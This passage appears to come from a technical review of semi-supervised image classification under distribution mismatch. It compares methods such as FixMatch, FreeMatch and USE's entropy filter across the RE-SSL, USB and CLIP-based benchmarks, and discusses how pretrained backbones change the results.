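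The size of the loss may be one reason plain pseudo-labelling and FixMatch behave differently when the data shift. Plain pseudo-labelling trains on an image only when its largest probability is at least 0.95, and then pushes that same prediction towards 1. The loss is therefore at most −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.05, and its derivative with respect to the class score is at most 0.05 in size. FixMatch takes the label from the weak copy and trains on the strong one, which may get a probability of only 0.30 for that class. The loss is then 1.20 and the derivative is 0.70 in size, 14 times that maximum. An accepted image can therefore change the network much more in FixMatch, which helps if the label is right and does damage if it is wrong.

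He and colleagues apply similar reasoning to pseudo-labelling and the Π-Model, but they blame the threshold for FixMatch's collapse.

The explanation has some problems, though. Most of the seven methods descend from FixMatch and share more than augmentation, so the division may reflect their ancestry. Augmentation would also be hard to test alone, because FixMatch with two weak copies fails even on a matched pool. UDA's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rises slightly with more outliers. And MTCF, which doesn't need strong augmentation, loses 31 points on CIFAR-10 when greyscale images replace colour ones. The pattern holds fairly well for outliers but not for every kind of mismatch.

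### A loss without pseudo-labels

All the rules above train on the network's own predictions. *Generalized Distribution-Free Semi-Supervised Learning with Risk Rewrite* (Hirose, Irobe and Kanamori, 2026) instead rearranges the ordinary supervised loss to use unlabelled images without guessing their labels.

Suppose a pool is 20% lynx and 80% deer. If every image in it had the label "deer", the average loss would contain a correct part from the deer and a wrong part from the lynxes. The labelled lynxes give an estimate of the wrong part, so the method can subtract it:

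deer part of the loss = pool's average loss as "deer" − 0.2 × labelled lynxes' average loss as "deer"

If the pool's average loss is 0.70 and the lynxes' average loss is 2.5, weighted by 0.2, the deer part is 0.70 − 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.20. The calculation needs no labelled deer and doesn't assume that the classes form separate clusters. It also uses no pseudo-labels, so wrong ones can't reinforce themselves.

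Earlier work did this for two classes. Hirose and colleagues extend it to any number of classes and find the combination of these estimates that varies least from sample to sample. They show that unlabelled data help most when the number of labels in each class is out of proportion to the true class sizes, for example when a class that makes up most of the pool has only a few labels.

The method avoids confirmation bias, but it needs the true class shares, which ACR and SimPro struggle to estimate, and it assumes that the pool contains only known classes. If outliers such as trucks replaced 10% of the pool above and had an average loss of 3 as "deer", the pool's average would rise to 0.93. The deer part would be 0.43 instead of 0.20, and training could lower it by teaching the model to call trucks deer.

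### Whether the rankings carry over to other datasets

He and colleagues also ran RE-SSL on CIFAR-100, on ImageNet-100 (a hundred classes from ImageNet) and on CUB, a collection of bird photographs sorted by species. Each cell gives the accuracy on the clean pool and then under the heaviest contamination, in percent:

| Method | CIFAR-10, 100 labels | CIFAR-100, 1,000 labels | ImageNet-100, 5,000 labels | CUB, 5,000 labels |
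|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 61.7 | 42.2 | – | – |
| FixMatch | 61.2, 36.5 | 44.1, 17.6 | 28.2, 25.4 | 50.0, 49.4 |
| FlexMatch | 77.0, 63.8 | 44.3, 31.7 | 29.1, 28.5 | 52.9, 41.3 |
| FreeMatch | 76.0, 44.0 | 45.5, 35.4 | 29.6, 29.1 | 50.9, 41.0 |
| SoftMatch | 76.4, 60.7 | 45.5, 40.8 | 29.5, 28.0 | 51.0, 47.7 |
| VAT | 71.0, 63.9 | 44.6, 40.3 | 26.9, 26.3 | 51.0, 49.0 |
| UASD | 61.8, 61.8 | 41.5, 41.1 | 26.1, 25.8 | 66.8, 66.8 |
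| MTCF | 77.2, 69.2 | 24.8, 22.2 | 9.4, 9.8 | – |

MTCF does best on CIFAR-10 but has the lowest accuracy of these methods on the clean pools of CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100. Outliers can't be the cause, because clean pools have none. Jia and colleagues also measured MTCF at 28.0% on a clean CIFAR-100 pool, against 44.4% for the baseline. They gave MTCF a weight of 75 on the unlabelled loss, and perhaps settings that work for five classes don't work for 50.

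FreeMatch's results also vary by dataset. It collapses on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet-100 it is the most accurate method both on the clean pool and under the heaviest contamination.

CUB is the dataset that most contradicts the claim that adaptive thresholds are more stable. FixMatch lost 0.6 points there, while the adaptive methods, FlexMatch and FreeMatch, lost 11.6 and 9.9. He et al. calculate p-values of 0.86 for FixMatch's slope, 0.03 for FlexMatch's and 0.05 for FreeMatch's, so the adaptive methods' declines are probably not due to chance.

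UASD's 66.8% on CUB is strange, because it is 14 points above the next best method in the table and identical at every level of contamination. On both CIFAR datasets, UASD stays within about a point of the baseline. If the same were true on CUB, every other method would be far below the baseline even with a clean pool. A different training set-up or a mistake seems more likely, but this can't be confirmed without a supervised baseline for CUB.

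CIFAR-100 is the hardest test. Under the heaviest contamination, no method reaches the baseline's 42.2%, though the Π-Model comes close with 42.0%. SoftMatch is the only method that stays above the baseline up to the second-heaviest level, where it has 43.2%. It is the best choice for this dataset unless outliers make up more than about 80% of the pool.

The two benchmarks don't always agree on the same task either. FreeMatch's worst accuracy on CIFAR-10 with outliers is 64.0% in the results of Jia and colleagues and 44.0% in RE-SSL. The first figure should be the lower one, because the pool has no known-class images at Jia and colleagues' highest level of mismatch, while RE-SSL's still has some. FreeMatch's results also vary a lot in RE-SSL, with a standard deviation of up to six points over three seeds. In the reverse experiment, its accuracy went from 72.3% to 68.9% to 75.1% as the number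 of useful images rose. FreeMatch loses at least 17 points in both benchmarks, so it is surely unstable, but its last place in RE-SSL may be partly due to chance.

The two benchmarks are also not independent checks on each other. Both use the LAMDA-SSL toolkit and a ResNet-50 backbone, and in both, FixMatch gains much less from a clean pool than it does elsewhere. In tests by Kong and colleagues, FixMatch beat the baseline by 59 points on the animal task with five labels per class, even with outliers in the pool. In the two benchmarks, the largest gain by any method on a clean CIFAR-10 pool is about 19 points.

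Jia and colleagues trained every method with a learning rate of 0.0005, a sixtieth of the rate that Chen, Fu and colleagues used. A method designed for a higher rate and a longer run might behave differently. The rankings therefore apply to one toolkit with fairly short training and may not hold for FixMatch as its designers ran it.

### The closest thing to a test of all four methods

Literature searches found no study that runs FixMatch, CoMatch, OpenMatch and ACR together under all three kinds of data mismatch. Kong et al. and Chen, Shao et al. each compare FixMatch, CoMatch and OpenMatch on pools with outliers, but leave out ACR. Bae et al. compare FixMatch and OpenMatch with ADELLO, a method for imbalanced classes, but include neither CoMatch nor ACR.

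In *Hub for Outliers, Spokes for Inliers*, Yuan, Hou and colleagues (2026) test two data shifts together. The labelled set is balanced, with 10 or 25 images per class, while the unlabelled pool is imbalanced and also contains unknown classes. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, these outliers come from ten classes of ImageNet-127. The comparison covers 13 earlier methods, including FixMatch, FreeMatch, SoftMatch, SimPro and OpenMatch, but not CoMatch or ACR. The paper doesn't test wrong labels or damaged images.

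FixMatch did surprisingly well. On CIFAR-100 with ten labels per class, it was the most accurate of the 13 methods, at about 39.4%, ahead of every method designed for imbalance and every outlier detector. On SVHN with ten labels per class, FixMatch reached 89.7%, FreeMatch 89.1%, SoftMatch 86.3%, OpenMatch 84.9% and SimPro 59.6%. On ImageNet-100 with 25 labels per class, FreeMatch was the best of the older methods. CaliMatch, which is built to reject outliers, reached only 15.2% on ImageNet-100 with ten labels per class, about 12 points behind the new method.

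A specialised method can apparently do worse than a general one when the pool also has a problem the specialised method wasn't designed for. Outlier detectors assume balanced classes, and methods for imbalance assume that every image belongs to a known class. Yuan and colleagues' tests can't show whether any method collapsed, because they include supervised training only as an upper limit, not as a baseline trained on few labels.

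One method spreads the features of the known classes evenly around a central point, the hub. In each batch, it treats the most uncertain 10% of images as likely outliers and pulls their features towards the hub. It beat FixMatch by 3.25 points on CIFAR-100 with ten labels per class, its largest improvement over the best earlier method in any setting tested.

Handling the outliers accounts for little of this. In the ablation, that step added an average of 2.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100, while compact class clusters added 10.5 points on CIFAR-10 with four labels per class. The fixed 10% share is also a weakness, because the method would push a tenth of each batch towards the hub even if the pool contained no outliers.

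Nobody has compared all four methods, and the amount of computing required doesn't explain why. Testing class frequencies, outliers and corruption separately, at five levels each plus a shared clean setting, takes 16 settings. With three seeds and four methods, that is 192 training runs, plus the supervised baselines. Chen, Fu and colleagues needed about 620 runs to study outliers alone.

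## What a pretrained backbone changes

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Progressive Feature Adjustment for Semi-supervised Learning from Pretrained Models* that researchers usually develop and test semi-supervised methods on networks that start from random weights. In practice, an image classifier often starts from a pretrained backbone, which has already learned general features from a large collection such as ImageNet. If good features protect a classifier against a bad pool, the collapses described so far may matter less to someone building a real system. The evidence is mixed. Pretraining greatly raises the supervised baseline and seems to reduce the damage for methods with a confidence threshold, but some methods still collapse.

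### Why good features should weaken the feedback loop

When FixMatch starts from random weights, it has to learn what dogs look like and how to separate them from cats at the same time, partly from its own predictions. A dog curled up on a sofa may not resemble any of the four labelled dog photos. A pretrained backbone probably already gives that dog features close to those of other dogs, so a classifier trained on so few labels has a good chance of getting it right. The feedback loop then has fewer wrong pseudo-labels to amplify.

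With 400 labelled CIFAR-100 images, FixMatch reaches about 51% accuracy after a full training run from random weights. A pretrained network that trains on 400 labels and no unlabelled images reaches 74%, so its first pseudo-labels should be better than those FixMatch produces at the end of training.

Pretraining should also make outliers easier to recognise. A network that has learned only about cats, dogs and horses may have no features that set a truck apart, whereas a pretrained one probably has them. But these features help only if they lower the classifier's confidence in its prediction for the truck.

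### The USB protocol

*USB* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is the standard test bed for pretrained semi-supervised learning. It covers 14 methods and 15 tasks, five each for images, text and sound. Its image backbones are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another. The team found that publicly released transformers overfitted, so for most image tasks it pretrained its own on the labelled ImageNet collection, at the task's image size.

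With a pretrained backbone, training takes 204,800 steps instead of about a million. Testing FixMatch on all 15 tasks takes 39 days on one graphics processor, compared with 335 days for five image datasets under the older protocol.

Two other settings probably limit the damage from wrong pseudo-labels. Each step uses 16 labelled and 16 unlabelled images, whereas the original FixMatch used seven unlabelled images per labelled one. On CIFAR-100, each transformer layer also learns at half the rate of the layer above it. Ten layers down, the rate is about a thousandth of the top layer's, so even a persistent error can hardly change the early features.

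Wang, Chen and colleagues compared backbones on CIFAR-100 with 400 labels. Pseudo-labelling, the Π-Model, Mean Teacher, VAT and MixMatch barely learned anything with a randomly initialised Wide ResNet, but all did reasonably well with the pretrained transformer. The same transformer without pretraining was the worst backbone in the comparison, so the improvement comes from pretraining and not the architecture.

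These are the accuracies in percent with the smallest number of labels for each image dataset:

| Dataset | Labels | Supervised baseline | FixMatch | CoMatch | MixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 64.4 | 69.6 | 64.3 | 62.6 |
| STL-10 | 20 | 53.0 | 57.9 | 70.3 | 51.0 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 20 | 72.9 | 87.5 | 94.8 | 70.1 |
| TissueMNIST (kidney cells) | 80 | 40.1 | 44.1 | 42.9 | 44.3 |
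| Semi-Aves (birds, imbalanced) | 5,959 | 58.5 | 68.3 | 58.6 | 62.8 |

FixMatch beats the baseline in all nine image settings, including the four with more labels that the table leaves out. MixMatch falls below the baseline in four of the nine, two of them on CIFAR-100, where the unlabelled data match the labelled data. Good features therefore don't guarantee that a method gains from unlabelled data, even when the two sets match.

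CoMatch gains a great deal on STL-10 and EuroSAT, which have ten classes each, but nothing on CIFAR-100 and Semi-Aves, which have 100 and 200. The small batches may explain the difference. Sixteen unlabelled images form 120 pairs, and with 100 equally common classes only about one of those pairs shares a class, so CoMatch's graph has almost nothing to link.

For the image tasks, USB reports the best accuracy each run reached at any checkpoint. This makes the comparison between slow and fast learners fairer, but it would hide a network that peaked early and then collapsed.

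### How USE filters the pool

USB contains no systematic test of outliers. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *USE*, add one, together with a filter that cleans the pool before semi-supervised training starts. USE stands for Uncertainty Structure Estimation, and it works as follows:

1. A proxy model trains on the labelled images alone.
2. The proxy predicts class probabilities for every unlabelled image, and USE computes their entropy, −Σ p ln p. This is 0 when one class has all the probability and ln 100 ≈ 4.61 when 100 classes share it equally.
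3. USE draws a smooth density curve of all these entropies and compares it with a flat line, the density that the pool would have if every entropy were equally common. For 100 classes the line is at 1/4.61 = 0.217.
4. The threshold is the first point where the density curve falls through the flat line. USE deletes every image with a higher entropy.

An entropy threshold can keep images that FixMatch's confidence threshold excludes. If the proxy gives a photo a 50% chance of being a cat and a 50% chance of being a dog, the entropy is only 0.69, so the photo will usually stay in the pool. FixMatch would leave it out of the loss until one of the two probabilities reached 0.95.

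With 200 labels, the proxy's entropies for known-class images cluster near zero. Those for house-number digits (SVHN) are high, and those for photographs from Tiny ImageNet are spread almost evenly. These patterns have consequences for the filter that are easiest to see in an idealised example. Suppose the entropies of known-class images follow an exponential curve with an average of 1, near outliers are spread perfectly evenly, and far outliers all have high entropy:

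| Pool | Threshold | Known-class images kept | Outliers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.53 | 78% | – |
| 80% near outliers | 1.53 | 78% | 33% |
| 50% far outliers | 0.83 | 57% | 0% |

Near outliers don't move the threshold, because they add a flat layer to the density curve, which USE compares with a flat line. But a third of them pass the filter, and they would still make up 63% of the filtered pool. Far outliers are all removed, but they take up a share of the total density, which lowers both the known-class peak and the threshold. At 80% far outliers, the known-class peak in this example would not reach the flat line. The first downward crossing would then come after the outliers' peak, so USE would keep nearly everything.

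The real entropies must lie closer to zero than in the example, since the filter still worked with 80% digits in the pool.

### What happened with and without the filter

Chen, Liu and colleagues use all 100 classes of CIFAR-100, with 200 or 1,000 labelled images. The pool always contains 50,000 CIFAR-100 images, and they add Tiny ImageNet photographs or SVHN digits until outliers make up as much as 80% of it, or 200,000 images. When the source has too few images, some of the outliers are altered copies of others.

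The table below shows results for 200 labels, in percent. Each cell gives the accuracy without the filter, then with it. The supervised baseline is 64.7%.

| Method | Clean pool | 80% Tiny ImageNet | 80% SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labelling | 67.6, 67.4 | 65.7, 67.4 | 66.5, 68.0 |
| FixMatch | 67.5, 66.6 | 64.0, 65.3 | 69.6, 66.2 |
| FlexMatch | 70.8, 72.1 | 67.0, 68.1 | 68.1, 67.0 |
| UDA | 71.3, 73.2 | 66.1, 66.4 | 70.8, 67.8 |
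| MixMatch | 63.4, 66.2 | 58.7, 66.4 | 49.1, 65.4 |
| VAT | 69.8, 73.2 | 55.8, 70.4 | 70.6, 70.6 |

Without filtering, FixMatch loses 3.5 points with Tiny ImageNet outliers, ending just below the baseline, and gains two with SVHN. MixMatch, which has no confidence threshold, collapses with SVHN to almost 16 points below the baseline. VAT collapses with Tiny ImageNet but is unaffected by SVHN, and it's hard to explain why its pattern is the reverse of MixMatch's. A pretrained backbone therefore doesn't make every method safe. It seems to work well with a confidence threshold, probably because the threshold can only reject outliers if the features lead the classifier to give them low confidence.

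The filter keeps MixMatch and VAT from collapsing, but it does little for methods that already have a threshold. With SVHN, it lowers the average accuracy of FixMatch, FlexMatch and UDA by 0.9, 0.2 and 1.3 points, even though the paper describes the improvement as consistent. Filtered MixMatch is another method that is stable because its gains are small. Its accuracy stays between 65.4% and 66.4% at every level of contamination, only one or two points above the baseline. The images that pass the filter are mostly ones the proxy could already classify, so the network can't learn much from them.

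Some of the gain is unrelated to outliers, because VAT and UDA also improve on the clean pool. There the filter can only remove images from known classes, presumably difficult ones that would have received wrong labels.

With 1,000 labels, the filter raises the average accuracy of all six methods with both kinds of outlier, but some of that gain probably comes from repairing a fault in the clean runs. Without the filter, FixMatch gets 79.4% on the clean pool and 84.9% when Tiny ImageNet photographs are added to make up 20% of the pool. FlexMatch, UDA and VAT also gain more than five points, and outliers are unlikely to be that useful. With outliers in the pool, FixMatch falls from 84.9% to 81.2% as the share of Tiny ImageNet rises from 20% to 80%, losing most of its gain over the 80.1% baseline.

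Chen, Liu and colleagues do not report how much their results varied between seeds. In USB, the standard deviations for the same six methods with 200 labels range from 0.6 to 1.4 points, so many of the smaller differences could be chance. In a separate test on Yelp restaurant reviews, the filter changed average accuracy by less than one point for every method.

USE also borrows the RE-SSL scores and misreads one of them. For He and colleagues, a smaller global magnitude means more stable accuracy, but USE says that the filter "consistently increases" global magnitude and calls this an improvement. Its summary of the scores uses upward arrows to mean "better", and the text seems to take them for increases. The conclusion is still right, because the published CIFAR-100 values, averaged over the six methods, fall in all four comparisons.

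### FixMatch loses 4 points in one test and 26 in another

In RE-SSL, FixMatch fell from 44.1% to 17.6% on CIFAR-100, against a baseline of 42.2%. It is tempting to put the difference from USE down to pretraining, but the two experiments have little in common apart from the source of the known-class images:

| | RE-SSL | USE |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
| Known classes | 50 | 100 |
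| Labels | 1,000 | 200 or 1,000 |
| Known-class images in the pool | About 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Outliers | The other 50 CIFAR-100 classes | Tiny ImageNet or SVHN |
| Outliers' largest share of the pool | About 83% | 80% |
| Supervised baseline | 42.2% | 64.7% or 80.1% |
| FixMatch, clean pool to worst pool | 44.1% to 17.6% | 67.5% to 63.6% with 200 labels |

The smaller pool alone could matter a lot, since FixMatch apparently had only a tenth as many useful images as in USE. RE-SSL's outliers are also more closely related to the known classes, because they come from the same dataset and have the same style.

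The backbones may not differ as one would expect. Chen, Liu and colleagues say only that they use vision transformers within the USB framework, but they almost certainly used USB's pretrained network. Their baseline with 200 labels is 64.7%, close to USB's 64.4%, and a transformer with random weights would have done far worse.

He and colleagues describe their backbone only as a ResNet-50, without saying whether it was pretrained. Jia and colleagues, who used the same toolkit, list a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. On nearly the same CIFAR-10 task, their supervised baseline was 64.3% and RE-SSL's was 61.7%, so RE-SSL's network was quite possibly pretrained too. If so, the comparison is between two pretrained networks, one of which collapsed.

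That would fit USB's finding about image size. A backbone pretrained on large photographs may be a poor starting point for images 32 pixels wide. USB pretrained its transformer on images of that size. The supervised baseline is a better guide to feature quality than whether a backbone was pretrained, and by that measure RE-SSL's features were much worse than USB's.

### Pretraining data that overlap with the test

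Benchmark results with pretrained networks may be too optimistic, because the pretraining data often contain the kinds of objects being tested. ImageNet has many of the same kinds of animals and vehicles as CIFAR-100. A backbone that has learned them from labelled photographs has little left to learn from an unlabelled pool, so a semi-supervised method built on it has only a small gain to lose when the data shift.

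The overlap also affects the outliers. Tiny ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, so the backbone in USE had very probably learned the correct labels of the "unknown" classes during pretraining. A heart ultrasound classifier would not have this advantage when given a kidney scan.

Wang, Chen and colleagues recognised part of the problem. Because STL-10 consists of ImageNet images, they pretrained the transformer for that dataset without labels, "to avoid cheating", by training it to reconstruct hidden parts of images. Its baseline was only 53.0% with 20 labels, which suggests that much of the benefit elsewhere comes from ImageNet's labels. The pretraining data may still have included some of the test images.

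The kidney cells in TissueMNIST better represent an unfamiliar task. With 80 labels, the baseline reaches 40.1% accuracy and FixMatch adds four points, while training on every image's label reaches 70.9%. USB suggests that biased pseudo-labels may hold the methods back. No experiment described here adds outliers to a dataset like this one, where pretraining should offer the least protection.

Pretraining can still help when the unlabeled pool is messy and the images are unusual. On Semi-iNat, pretraining more than doubled FixMatch's small lead over the baseline, though that network was pretrained on Semi-iNat's own images, including the unlabeled pool.

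### Fine-tuning without the unlabelled pool

The simplest protection against a bad pool is to ignore it. Lv, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlabeled Data or Pre-trained Model*, compare semi-supervised methods with CLIP, a model that learned to match images with their captions from a huge collection of pairs. CLIP can classify a photo without any training on the task, by checking whether it fits the text "cat" better than "dog". To adapt it, they keep the weights of CLIP fixed and train only a few added vectors, called prompts, on the labelled images. PromptSRC is the better of the two versions they tested. The table gives accuracies in percent:

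| Task | Best semi-supervised result | CLIP without training | CLIP with PromptSRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40 labels | 88.6 | 79.3 | 86.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | 95.7 | 79.3 | 93.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 400 labels | 55.7 | 46.0 | 60.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 10,000 labels | 77.4 | 46.0 | 70.1 |
| STL-10, 1,000 labels | 94.8 | 97.4 | 98.6 |
| CIFAR-10 labels, CIFAR-100 pool | 80.1 | 79.3 | 92.3 |
| ImageNet-30 with outliers | 82.2 | 98.8 | 99.3 |
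| CIFAR-10-LT, ratio 100 | 84.5 | 79.3 | 86.5 |

CLIP does better on larger photographs and whenever the pool contains outliers, which can't affect it. On the imbalanced CIFAR-10-LT task, PromptSRC uses 50 labels, five per class. The semi-supervised methods use about 1,240 labels and 9,900 unlabelled images, yet ACR reaches only 81.6%.

Semi-supervised learning outperforms CLIP on the small CIFAR images when labels are plentiful or when the classifier has to sort the outliers into new classes. CLIP needs 224-pixel images, so smaller ones have to be enlarged, which blurs them. When Lv and colleagues shrank the STL-10 images from 96 to 16 pixels, CLIP's accuracy without further training fell from 97.4% to 49.3%.

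They also conclude that semi-supervised learning is better when classes are vague, as in ImageNet-127, where an abacus and an acoustic guitar both count as a "device". The evidence is unreliable because all five CLIP results they print for ImageNet-127 are identical to their CIFAR-100-LT results, down to the standard deviations. Somebody almost certainly copied the wrong numbers.

The comparison has a larger problem, which is that the semi-supervised results come from earlier papers, and the standard CIFAR ones used networks that started from random weights. Combining them with USB's figures for CIFAR-100 with 400 labels gives a different picture:

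| Approach | Uses the pool | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FixMatch from random weights | Yes | 51.2% |
| CLIP with PromptSRC | No | 60.3% |
| Pretrained transformer, labels only | No | 73.9% |
| Pretrained transformer with FixMatch | Yes | 80.5% |
| Pretrained transformer with ReMixMatch | Yes | 83.2% |

The pretrained transformer beats CLIP by 14 points without any unlabelled images, probably because it learned from images of the right size. Adding the pool of unlabelled images gains another seven to nine points. So when the pool is clean, there is no need to choose between unlabelled data and a pretrained model, though the pretrained weights contribute more on this task. Xu, Liao and colleagues, in *Revisiting Pretraining for Semi-Supervised Learning in the Low-Label Regime*, likewise attribute the best results with very few labels to better pretrained weights.

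Guo and colleagues call combining pretrained models with semi-supervised learning promising, and several methods already attempt it. Lv and colleagues describe GRIP, which tunes CLIP's prompts on pseudo-labels, and PromptKD, which trains a student model to imitate a larger one on a pool that includes outliers. They also cite work showing that heavy fine-tuning on imbalanced data damages a pretrained model's representation of rare classes, while changing only a small part of the model does much less harm. Changing less of the model probably also limits the harm from wrong pseudo-labels, since they can only damage features that training can change.

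Oliver and colleagues argued in 2018 that papers often underreport how well simple baselines do without unlabelled data. For a semi-supervised classifier with a pretrained backbone, the baseline to report is the same pretrained model, fine-tuned with equal care on the labelled images alone.
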